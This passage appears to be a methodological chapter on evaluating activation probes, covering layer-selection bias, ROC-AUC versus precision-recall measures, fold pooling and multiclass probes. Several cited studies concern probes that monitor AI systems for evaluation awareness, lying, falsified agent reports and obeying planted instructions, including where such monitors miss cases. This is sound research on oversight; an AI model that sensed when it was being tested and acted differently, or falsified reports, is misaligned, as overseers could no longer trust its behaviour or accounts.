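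Nesting matters most when a claim depends on a small difference. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied a model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. Before the model had reasoned about the decision, a probe predicted it with a ROC-AUC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier that saw only the text. They chose the probe's layer within the training data. Choosing it on the test data could have been enough to produce the gap of 0.033. This concern doesn't apply to the probe's score after the reasoning, which was 0.976.

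Strictly, rescaling and PCA also belong inside the inner loop. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) fitted them once per outer training part when probing whether a text was written by a person or an AI, so the inner validation folds had already influenced them. Refitting them within every inner split lowered d′, a measure of sensitivity derived from ROC-AUC, by 0.03 on average for one set of texts. Near a ROC-AUC of 0.92, that is a drop of about 0.003 in ROC-AUC.

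Comparing ordinary with nested cross-validation shows how much selection inflates a score only if the ordinary version uses whichever setting scored best. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares the two methods on two models, finds differences of +0.005 and −0.026, and concludes that selection did not inflate its scores. But its ordinary version used a fixed setting of eight dimensions, so these differences don't measure the inflation from choosing the best-scoring setting.

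### A validation set, or a depth fixed in advance

With plenty of data, a single validation set can replace the inner loop. The researcher splits the data into three parts, trains probes on the first, uses the second to choose the layer and settings, and scores the chosen probe once on the third.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes to judge whether a model's answer is correct. For each model and type of probe, they chose the layer with the highest validation ROC-AUC on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and used it on every test set. Their best probe for Gemma-2-2b scored 0.814 on the validation data and 0.759 on the TriviaQA test data. The test score is the one to report because the validation score was used to choose the layer, although that choice probably explains only a small part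 of the drop. The validation data came from 2,000 questions, enough to limit how much chance could raise the chosen layer's score. It also contained many answers per question, whereas the test set kept at most one right and one wrong answer.

If the test data come from separate datasets, ordinary cross-validation on the training data is enough to choose the layer and settings. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) searched 32 layers this way, keeping paired examples in the same fold, and chose the earliest layer with the highest ROC-AUC.

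The simplest way to avoid inflating the score is to fix the depth before looking at any results. A depth chosen after seeing how scores vary by layer doesn't qualify, even if it is a round fraction of the network's depth. To compare models, Laubrock reports every probe at two thirds of the network's depth, or about layer 21 of 32. A fixed depth may miss the layer where the target is easiest to decode, so the score may be too low. But it gives every model one attempt, whereas searching all layers gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. *Character Information in Language Models* avoids that problem by probing 12 evenly spaced layers in every model.

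### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

Researchers who want to report the highest score across all layers can measure how high that score would be by chance. They shuffle the labels, rerun the whole procedure, including the search over layers, and record the highest score. They repeat this many times. The highest score with the real labels then has to exceed these shuffled-label scores, rather than just the usual chance level of 0.5.

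Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this test on a direction that separates true from false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The data were 45 pairs of statements that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Each of 200 runs randomly swapped the labels within pairs and searched all 29 layers again. The best layer scored 0.588 on average, and in 5% of runs it scored about 0.664 or more. By the calculation above, 29 independent layers would have averaged about 0.62. The lower average is consistent with correlated layers, though the pairing of the statements may also affect it. With the real labels, the best layer scored 0.938, far above its score in any of the runs with swapped labels. The test shows that the signal is real, but it doesn't correct the 0.938 for the optimism that comes from picking the best layer.

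Each run must use the same shuffled labels at every layer. Separate shuffles would make the layers look independent, so the highest scores from shuffled labels would be too high and the test too strict. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) follows this rule when it searches for the most similar pair of layers in two networks, and traces the method to a 1993 procedure by Westfall and Young. For other statistics, separate shuffles would make the test too lenient. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the depth at which a property of proteins becomes decodable, and requires five consecutive layers above a threshold. Correlated layers meet this requirement by chance more often than independent ones do, so separate shuffles would underestimate the rate of false positives.

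Thousands of extra fits can be slow with logistic regression. *Excess Separability* (2026) instead uses ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The researcher computes this matrix once per layer and fold, and each shuffle requires only one multiplication. By the paper's estimate, 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

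When a layer is chosen for its high score, a control tested only at that layer is too easy to beat. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built directions meant to separate test prompts from ordinary use, and chose the best of 80 layers using the same dataset they reported the score on. The direction they went on to use scored 0.816. Their random control direction scored 0.517, but they tested it only at the layer already chosen for the real direction. A fair control would also use the random direction's best score across all 80 layers.

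### What survived in research on evaluation awareness

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) ran the same kind of control on later studies of the same question. These studies take the average activation on prompts that announce a test, subtract the average on prompts that don't, and measure how well the resulting direction separates new prompts. The score is the maximum over layers of |ROC-AUC − 0.5|. The absolute value gives chance two ways to raise the score, since a direction that ranks the prompts the wrong way round also scores well.

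As a control, Noël randomly flipped which prompt in each pair was labeled the test prompt, so the resulting directions carried no information about testing, and kept everything else the same, including the maximum over layers. Across four models and two prompt formats, these control directions scored 70% to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published value was 0.190, while the control directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. No model's score exceeded its control by two standard deviations in both formats. Besides the search over layers, the control scores reflect differences in wording between the two kinds of prompt in the scoring set, which let even an arbitrary direction separate them to some extent.

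The published values in that test came from *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026), a study of 11 models whose main claim is about how the depth of the best layer changes with model size. When Noël resampled the test items, the peak layer moved across a median of 26% of the layers (about eight in a 32-layer network) and as many as 83%. The top layers have nearly equal scores, so small changes in the data can change which one scores highest. The depth may shift with model size, but a single peak layer per model can't establish that. Noël recommends reporting how often each layer scores highest across resamples.

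*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reported that the score rises with model size across 15 models. This trend did hold up when Noël estimated how much of each score came from the search over layers, a median of 30%, and subtracted it. The correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the inflation was similar for small and large models. This was a milder correction than the one with meaningless directions, which Noël could not run on these 15 models. Noël also found that whether such trends rise or fall can depend on how the prompts are worded, so this test alone does not confirm the claim.

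### Choosing between methods

The same bias arises when researchers compare types of probe. If they try 20 versions of a new method and report the best test score, the new method may look better than an old one just because they tried more versions of it.

Kantamneni and colleagues used a rule they call the "quiver of arrows" to test whether sparse autoencoders improve probes without inflating the score. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five standard methods, including logistic regression and nearest neighbours, had the highest validation ROC-AUC, and recorded its test ROC-AUC. Then they added the autoencoder probes to the set and repeated the process. They measured the value of the autoencoder probes as the difference between the two test scores, averaged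 over datasets.

Here is a made-up case:

| | Validation ROC-AUC | Test ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard method | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| New method | 0.91 | 0.87 |

Without the new method, the rule gives a score of 0.89. With it, the rule selects the new method and the score falls to 0.87. Picking by test score would give 0.89 both times. Under that approach, adding a method can never lower the result, and even a useless one will occasionally raise it by luck.

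With ample, balanced data, the rule picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a small leak of test information, since they used test scores to decide which autoencoders to include. That would favour the autoencoders, so it can't explain the negative result.

The rule also requires a strong set of standard methods. On 60 of the datasets, autoencoder probes that combined information from all tokens beat a last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use all tokens and the version of each method was chosen on validation data.

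The rule works only if the validation data resemble the test data. When Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training and validation labels, or tested on a different kind of text, they dropped the rule and compared logistic regression with a single autoencoder probe.

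## What does ROC-AUC say about a probe, and what does it hide?

A probe gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. Accuracy, precision and recall all depend on that threshold. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice by covering every possible threshold. It compares two classes, so in the invented dataset it can measure how well a probe separates fear from everything else.

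Suppose the probe gives three fear texts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four non-fear texts scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the table, the threshold drops past one text at a time. The false positive rate is the share of non-fear texts that the probe flags as fear.

| Threshold | Fear texts flagged | Other texts flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
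| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots recall upwards and the false positive rate to the right. Each fear text lifts the curve by a third, and each other text moves it right by a quarter. The area underneath therefore consists of four columns, each a quarter wide:

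(1/3 + 2/3 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

Each column belongs to one of the other texts, and its height is the share of fear texts that score higher than that text. The average height is therefore the share of all pairs, one fear text and one other text, in which the fear text scores higher. Counting pairs gives the same result. The fear text at 0.9 beats all four others, the one at 0.6 beats three, and the one at 0.4 beats two, which makes 9 wins in 12 pairs, or 0.75. In general, with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives,

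ROC-AUC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (n₁ n₀)

A tie between a positive and a negative text counts as half because both cross the threshold together, so the ROC curve rises diagonally through their rectangle and leaves half its area under the curve. A probe that gives every text the same score therefore gets exactly 0.5.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the probe divided all seven scores by ten, the area would still be 0.75, but with a threshold of 0.5 the probe would no longer flag anything. A high area is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are accurate or that the default threshold is sensible. This is not a problem for some questions. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses ROC-AUC as its main measure because it studies how well a model's internal states separate lies from honest answers, and it leaves limits on false alarms to later work.

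### Areas below 0.5

If the area under the ROC curve is below 0.5, the negatives tend to score higher than the positives. Reversing the sign of every score turns an area of a into 1 − a, so a probe with an area of 0.1 separates the classes as well as one with 0.9, but in the wrong direction. An area of 0.5 usually means that the scores are useless, but if fear texts got both the highest and the lowest scores, the area could be 0.5 even though the scores contained a lot of information.

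A probe learns from its training labels which class should score higher, so a test ROC-AUC well below 0.5 needs an explanation. It may be chance, since 0.42 isn't unusual for an uninformative probe tested on 50 positives and 50 negatives. Other possible explanations are that test examples are near-duplicates of training examples but have the opposite labels, or that the relationship between the activations and the target is reversed in the test data.

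Some researchers fold the AUC, a, around 0.5 by reporting the larger of a and 1 − a, or the distance |a − 0.5|, as in the studies of evaluation awareness that Noël re-examined. This is reasonable for a direction found without labels, since its sign is arbitrary, but it can make a trained probe's failure look like a success. Suppose a fear probe trained on forum posts gets an AUC of 0.3 on emails, so a random calm email outscores a random fearful one 70% of the time. Reporting the larger of a and 1 − a would turn that 0.3 into 0.7.

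Folding also raises the chance level above 0.5. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, an uninformative probe has an average folded area of about 0.55. If the sign is unknown, the researcher can choose it on the training data and keep it for the test.

### Base rates and false alarms

Recall is a share of the positives and the false positive rate is a share of the negatives, so neither depends on how many positives or negatives there are. If each of the four other texts appeared ten times, the fear texts would score higher in 90 of 120 pairs, and the area under the ROC curve would still be 0.75. But precision at a threshold of 0.6 would fall from 67%, with two fear texts and one other text flagged, to 17%, with two fear texts and ten others flagged.

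This makes ROC-AUC useful for comparing datasets or models with different base rates. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when a language model calls a software tool incorrectly. They compared the probes by ROC-AUC because the share of incorrect calls ranged from about 9% to 16% among the models whose probes they analysed.

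The area is stable only if each class keeps the same mix of texts. Suppose a fear probe has an area of 0.75 on 100 fear texts and 900 others, and someone adds 9,000 weather reports that all score below every fear text. The area rises to (900 × 0.75 + 9,000) / 9,900 = 0.98, although the probe is no better at telling fear from anger. The rise comes from how easy the weather reports are to recognise, not from the imbalance, because 9,000 more texts like the original 900 would leave the area at about 0.75. But researchers often create imbalance by adding easy negatives.

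What ROC-AUC leaves out is how many false alarms a user will face. If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) writes it in its own notation. Take a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 90, and 99,900 harmless ones, of which it flags 999. Its precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. To get precision up to 50% at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

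Such differences barely show in the area. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that with many negatives, a large number of false positives may raise the false positive rate only slightly. The 999 false alarms above shift the curve to the right by 1% of its width. False positive rates below 1%, the only acceptable ones for many detectors, also make up 1% of the width, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. A probe that detects no positives until its false positive rate reaches 5%, and all of them after that, still has an area of 0.95.

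### Measuring the top of the ranking

Two imaginary probes for fear show what other measures can add. Both are tested on the 100 fear texts and 900 others. Probe A ranks 80 fear texts above everything else and scatters the remaining 20 at random among the others. Probe B ranks 90 of the others first, then all 100 fear texts, then the remaining 810 others.

| Measure | Chance level | Probe A | Probe B |
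|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 1% | 80% | 0% |
| Recall at 10% false positives | 10% | 82% | 100% |
| Partial area up to 10%, standardised | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Average precision | 0.10, the base rate | 0.85 | 0.33 |

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the height of the ROC curve at one point. Its chance level equals the chosen rate, since a probe that flags texts at random flags the same share of both classes. The partial area covers the curve only up to a maximum false positive rate f. Because its raw value A can't exceed f, researchers usually rescale it:

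standardised partial area = ½ × [1 + (A − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)]

Chance would give an area of f²/2, so a probe at chance scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve. It is the mean of the precision values at each positive, going down the ranking, which for the seven texts is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.76. Calculating the area as a sum like this also avoids joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that this is a mistake, even though it is correct on a ROC curve.

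Nobody can work out recall at a low false positive rate from the area alone. If the scores of both classes followed bell curves of equal width, there would be a formula,

R = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − F))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An area of 0.95 would then mean 75% recall at 5% false positives and 50% at 1%. Real probes can be far from this in either direction. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents has an area of 0.979, which by the formula would give recall of 79% at 2% false positives and 71% at 1%. The measured values are 56.8% and 18.9%, although the comparison is loose because the false positive rate refers to single neutral turns and the recall to whole runs.

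In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) measured both the ROC-AUC and the detections of several monitors. Gao used separate calibration data to set thresholds that would, with 95% confidence, keep the false positive rate at or below 5% or 10%. The table shows results for the 5% limit.

| What the monitor predicts | ROC-AUC | Recall | Actual false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |
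| The model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| An agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 0% |

The first two monitors combine a probe with information from the text, and the third uses activations only. The 64% recall in the first row is probably lower than it would be at exactly 5% false positives, because with only 69 negative calibration examples, the threshold had to be as high as the highest-scoring of them. The bell-curve formula would give only 48% at the false positive rate actually reached. In the last row, the area compares individual attempts, whereas recall counts cases that group up to ten attempts. Even so, the monitor missed all 38 positive cases, which nobody would expect from an area of 0.922.

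A change to a probe can also lower its ROC-AUC while raising its recall at a given threshold setting. Gao retrained the refusal probe to maximise the area under its ROC curve up to a 10% false-positive rate. The full ROC-AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, and there were fewer false positives. However, Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this result doesn't show that the method reliably improves detectors.

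In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) report both ROC-AUC and recall at a 1% false positive rate throughout. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or hundreds or thousands of them. The table shows the average effect of the extra negatives on their five best types of probe.

| Test data | Change in ROC-AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
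|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | +0.012 | −0.031 |

Extra negatives raise ROC-AUC in every case, but the second column suggests that they make a spam filter slightly worse at strict thresholds when it moves from emails to text messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim use test sets with equal numbers of positives and negatives to keep imbalance from distorting the scores. Neither measure depends on the base rate, so the balance isn't strictly necessary, but it does no harm if there are enough negatives.

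The lowest false positive rate you can measure depends on the number of negatives. A test fold of the invented dataset has 180 texts that don't express fear, so a limit of 1% allows only one false alarm, and one odd text can change the result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives recall at 1% false positives only for test sets with at least 100 negatives. For five probes tested on unfamiliar examples of deception, that recall was between 1.8% and 7.5%, close to the chance level of 1%. The probe with 1.8% recall had a higher ROC-AUC (0.679) than a probe with 2.3% recall (0.571).

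The partial area depends less on a few texts than recall at a single threshold does. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared their probe with three language models that read the text, using 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests about computer security. The probe had the highest full area, 0.962, against 0.948 to 0.957 for the language models. At false-positive rates up to 10%, it had the lowest standardised partial area, 0.867, against 0.877 to 0.893. The standard errors of the partial areas are around 0.01, so the smallest of these gaps may be due to chance.

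Someone who needs to catch most positives can fix recall at, say, 90% and measure the false positive rate, which would also be 90% for random guessing. In most of the models that Yeats and colleagues analysed, probes for incorrect tool calls had ROC-AUCs above 0.80 at most layers. But catching 90% of the incorrect calls meant flagging about 34% of the correct ones in the largest models and 50–60% in models with around 8 billion parameters.

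### Are precision-recall curves better when positives are rare?

Many researchers say that ROC-AUC can mislead when positives are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier give the main argument. They describe a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. Its precision is 60% on ten positives and ten negatives, but 33% on five positives and fifteen negatives. Both results are the same point on a ROC plot, so someone who looks only at the plot may overestimate how useful the classifier is on the second dataset. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, accepts this argument and selects its models by average precision. It also reports ROC-AUC and warns that average precision isn't comparable between datasets with different base rates.

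Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that class imbalance doesn't inflate ROC-AUC. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 examples with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. Across these ratios, ROC-AUC stayed the same on average for the same classifiers, but precision-recall area changed drastically. For readers who care about the top of the ranking, they recommend the partial ROC area, which the base rate doesn't affect either.

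They also show that subtracting the chance level from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, doesn't remove the effect of the base rate. For the seven texts, average precision is 0.76, which is 1.8 times the base rate of 3/7. With ten copies of each negative, the ranking stays the same, but average precision falls to 0.43, which is 6.2 times the new base rate of 3/43. Yeats and colleagues divide by the base rate to compare models, and find higher values for larger models. Some of that difference may come from the larger models' lower error rates, though the larger models also have higher ROC-AUC, which the base rate doesn't affect.

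Another correction replaces precision and recall with "gains", as the software package *meval* (2025) does:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

with the same formula for recall. Substituting the earlier formula for precision reduces the precision gain to 1 − F/R, from which the base rate has disappeared. It remains in the recall gain, so the area under the resulting curve can still change with the base rate.

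Both areas are computed from the same information. *Resolving power* (2023) cites a proof by Davis and Goadrich that each ROC curve corresponds to exactly one precision-recall curve for a given dataset. If one probe's ROC curve is never below another's, both areas rank the two probes the same way. The rankings can disagree only if the ROC curves cross, as those of Probes A and B do. When they do disagree, the probe that does better at low false positive rates has the larger precision-recall area.

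McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, work out exactly how the two areas weight mistakes. In the ranking of the seven texts, a fear text is directly below another text in two places, at 0.7 and 0.6 and at 0.5 and 0.4. Swapping either pair corrects one mistake:

| | ROC-AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.75 | 0.76 |
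| Upper pair swapped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lower pair swapped | 0.83 | 0.81 |

ROC-AUC rises by 1/12 either way, while average precision rises more than twice as much for the upper pair. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, whatever the base rate. They recommend ROC-AUC for comparisons with no particular use in mind and for tasks where misses are worse, such as screening for cancer. They recommend precision-recall area when false positives are worse, as in selecting a few molecules for expensive experiments.

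When data mix groups with different base rates, selecting by precision-recall area can favor the group with more positives. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other. Repeatedly choosing the ranking with the best precision-recall area improved the first group's ROC-AUC and reduced the second's, whereas choosing by ROC-AUC improved both. The effect was milder and not always present in real datasets, where the groups' base rates differed less. Selecting a probe for harmful requests by precision-recall area could similarly favor one language over another if harmful requests are more common in it.

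McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. But their argument is mainly about choosing between models, and they set aside the complaint that ROC-AUC looks misleadingly high. That complaint matters when papers on probes present a single number as evidence that a detector works, as they often do. Precision-recall area on the test set doesn't resolve it unless the test set has the same base rate as the traffic the detector will face. It is more informative to report recall at a false positive rate that users could tolerate, and to use the formula to calculate precision at the expected base rate. ROC-AUC is the better choice for testing whether a target is decodable at all, because its chance level is always 0.5.

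### Averaging over folds or pooling the predictions

Cross-validation gives every text a score, but the scores in different folds come from different probes. Suppose fold one has a positive at 0.9 and a negative at 0.8, and fold two has a positive at 0.3 and a negative at 0.2. Each fold has a ROC-AUC of 1.0, so the average is also 1.0. Pooling the four scores adds two positive-negative pairs. The positive at 0.9 is above the negative at 0.2, but the positive at 0.3 is below the negative at 0.8. Three of the four pairs are now in the right order, so the pooled ROC-AUC is 0.75.

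Both probes rank their own texts perfectly, and the pooled area is lower only because one of them gives higher scores overall. Such offsets are common because each probe learns its own constant b from its training texts. Mozaffari and Nadi (2026) note in *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* that when there is little or no signal, pooling usually biases the area downwards, especially if the folds have different class proportions. A fold with many fear texts leaves fewer of them for training, so folds with more positives get lower scores. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, in which uninformative probes can get a pooled area of 0.

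For their own study of eye movements, Mozaffari and Nadi compare only texts' equivalents, the recordings, within the same fold, and they give the folds similar class proportions. Applied to texts, the calculation is

within-fold ROC-AUC = (pairs won in all folds) / (pairs in all folds)

with ties again counted as half. The cost is that it uses fewer pairs. With five stratified folds, each fold has 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs of a fear text and another text, or 18,000 in total, while pooling would use all 90,000. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that averaging over folds removes the downward bias but gives noisy estimates on small datasets. Leaving out one positive and one negative at a time solves both problems, but for fear it would take 90,000 fits.

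Averaging precision-recall areas is riskier because their chance level changes with each fold's class proportions. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) warns that this can make results look too good, and recommends a normalised area that reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

For measures that use a threshold, researchers can pool decisions instead of scores. They set each fold's threshold on its training data and add up the hits and false alarms across folds. The false positive rate is then based on all 900 negatives, without comparing scores from different probes. Pooled and averaged results can differ if the folds differ in size. Baygin and colleagues give an example in which accuracy is 90% on a fold of 10 cases and 80% on a fold of 90, so the average is 85% but the pooled accuracy is 81%. They explain that the pooled figure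 describes a random case, while the average describes a random fold and may be preferable if each fold is a group that deserves equal weight.

ROC-AUC is undefined for a fold that contains only one class, because there are no pairs of positive and negative examples to compare. Even with stratification, grouped folds can end up without any fear texts. Scoring such a fold as 0.5 would wrongly pull the average towards chance. In the within-fold formula, the fold adds no pairs, but the researcher should report how many folds contributed.

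## How should a probe with more than two classes be trained and scored?

The invented dataset has three classes, but an ordinary logistic regression and a ROC curve each handle only two. One-versus-rest treats a problem with K classes as K yes-or-no problems, each setting one class against all the others. Researchers use the term both for a way of training a probe and for a way of scoring one, and either can be used without the other. For example, a researcher can train a single probe on all three classes at once and still score how well it separates fear from the other two classes.

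### Separate probes or a joint one

One-versus-rest training fits a separate logistic regression for each class k:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)), where z_k = w_k·h + b_k

Nothing ties the three probes together, so their probabilities needn't add up to 1. The text goes to the class with the highest probability.

A softmax classifier computes one sum per class in the same way, but it converts the sums into probabilities jointly:

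p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Training minimises the L2 penalty plus the total of −log p over the training texts, where p is the probability given to each text's correct class. The probe again predicts the class with the highest probability. The table shows the probabilities both methods give for the same sums, before and after adding 2.5 to every sum.

| | Neutral | Anger | Fear | Total |
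|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | −0.5 | −1.0 | −2.0 | |
| One-versus-rest | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| Softmax | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Sums plus 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | |
| One-versus-rest | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 2.32 |
| Softmax | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With one-versus-rest, a text can fit several classes or none, which suits emotions because a text can be both angry and fearful. Softmax depends only on the differences between the sums, and its probabilities always add up to 1, so it suits data in which every text has exactly one label.

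The two methods also treat class sizes differently. Of the 900 negatives for the fear probe, 700 are neutral, so one-versus-rest training mostly teaches it to tell fear from neutral rather than from anger. Researchers often give rare classes more weight to compensate. Counting each fear text nine times gives fear half of the total weight, but neutral texts still make up 78% of the other half. In a softmax classifier, weighting each text in inverse proportion to its class size gives each class a third of the total, so anger counts as much as neutral.

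Such weights distort the probabilities. A weighted one-versus-rest probe that had learned nothing would give every text a 50% probability of fear, although only 10% of the texts express it. A probe is calibrated if about 80% of the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 belong to the class, and likewise for other values. Even without weights, neither method guarantees calibration on new texts, because a probe with more dimensions than examples tends to be overconfident. Dividing the one-versus-rest probabilities by their sum makes them add up to 1 but doesn't calibrate them. Baygin and colleagues advise fitting any calibration within the training data, as with the scaler.

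### What a class direction means

In one-versus-rest training, the weights for fear point from the mixture of all other texts towards fear. If the dataset contained more anger, the direction would change. In a softmax classifier, the weights matter only in comparison with those of another class:

log(p_fear / p_anger) = (w_fear − w_anger)·h + (b_fear − b_anger)

Adding the same vector to all three weight vectors leaves every probability unchanged, so w_fear has no fixed meaning by itself. The L2 penalty removes this ambiguity because, among these equivalent solutions, it is smallest when the three vectors sum to zero. In that solution, w_fear describes how fear differs from the average of the classes.

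This matters to anyone who uses a probe's weights to change a model's behaviour. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) steer a model with differences between class vectors, which don't change when the same vector is added to every class vector. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve and trained probes to recognise its mean, which had nine possible values from 300 to 700. A softmax probe was 87% accurate at the first layer and 99% at the last.

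Sarfati and colleagues also tried one-versus-rest probes and found them "less efficient" at separating one class from all the others, though they give no figures. The arrangement of the classes may explain this. If three classes lie at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line, no single cut-off can separate the middle class from both of the others, as a one-versus-rest probe must. A softmax classifier can, for example with the sums z_k = 2kh − k², where h is the position and k is the class number. At position 2 these are 3, 4 and 3, so the classifier picks the middle class. In the experiment the activations lay along a curve, so a flat boundary can cut off a middle class, but only by a small margin if the curve is shallow.

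The class vectors in this study also changed smoothly from one mean to the next, so the vector for 350 could be approximated from those for 300 and 400. There is no reason to expect this of unordered classes such as cats, dogs and horses. Accuracy and F1 don't account for the order of classes, so mistaking 300 for 700 counts the same as mistaking it for 350.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

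Separate training makes sense when each class may have its own signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise truth probes for assuming that every statement is either true or false and that falsehood is simply the opposite of truth. Their datasets about cities, medicines and word meanings include a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." For each of 16 models, they trained three one-versus-rest probes, called is-true, is-false and is-neither, and combined them with a softmax over

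z_k = α_k g_k + β_k

where g_k is the output of probe k. Each probe needs its own scale α and offset β because separately trained probes don't share a scale, so an output of 2 from one may be weaker evidence than an output of 1 from another.

The combined probabilities add up to 1 but are still uncalibrated, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a step called conformal prediction, which lets the probe abstain. For each possible label, they measure how badly it fits:

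misfit = [1 − (p_k − highest other probability)] / 2

If the probabilities for true, false and neither are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the misfits are 0.35, 0.65 and 0.75. The cut-off is set on separate calibration data so that the correct label's misfit is at or below it 90% of the time. The probe answers only if exactly one label's misfit is at or below the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would answer "true" here, but with a cut-off of 0.7 "false" would also qualify, so it would abstain.

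One study scored a three-class probe by multiplying the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, by the share of statements that the probe answers. The probe scored above 0.7 in all but one of the 48 combinations of model and dataset. For comparison, the study used a two-class truth probe and counted a statement as "neither" when it fell outside that probe's conformal range. On word meanings, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two-class probe recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements, while the three-class probe recognised almost all of them.

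The comparison shows that low confidence in a two-class probe is a poor substitute for a third class. It doesn't show that separate training beats a softmax classifier, because the two-class probe had no "neither" examples to learn from. The third class may also be easier to detect than it sounds, because a probe could recognise invented names without using any information about truth. The is-neither probes often did well in early layers, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that these layers respond to unfamiliar combinations of tokens.

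A third class also allows the most probable label to have a probability below 0.5. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) apply the same kind of probe to 12 models and treat a statement as believed if "true" has the highest of three calibrated probabilities. Dies and colleagues point out that this threshold for belief can be as low as 0.33. For example, a statement counts as believed if "true" has a probability of 0.36 and the other two classes have 0.33 and 0.31, even though the alternatives total 64%.

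### F1 for each class and on average

Suppose a softmax probe for the invented dataset produces these cross-validated predictions:

| | Predicted neutral | Predicted anger | Predicted fear |
|---|---|---|---|
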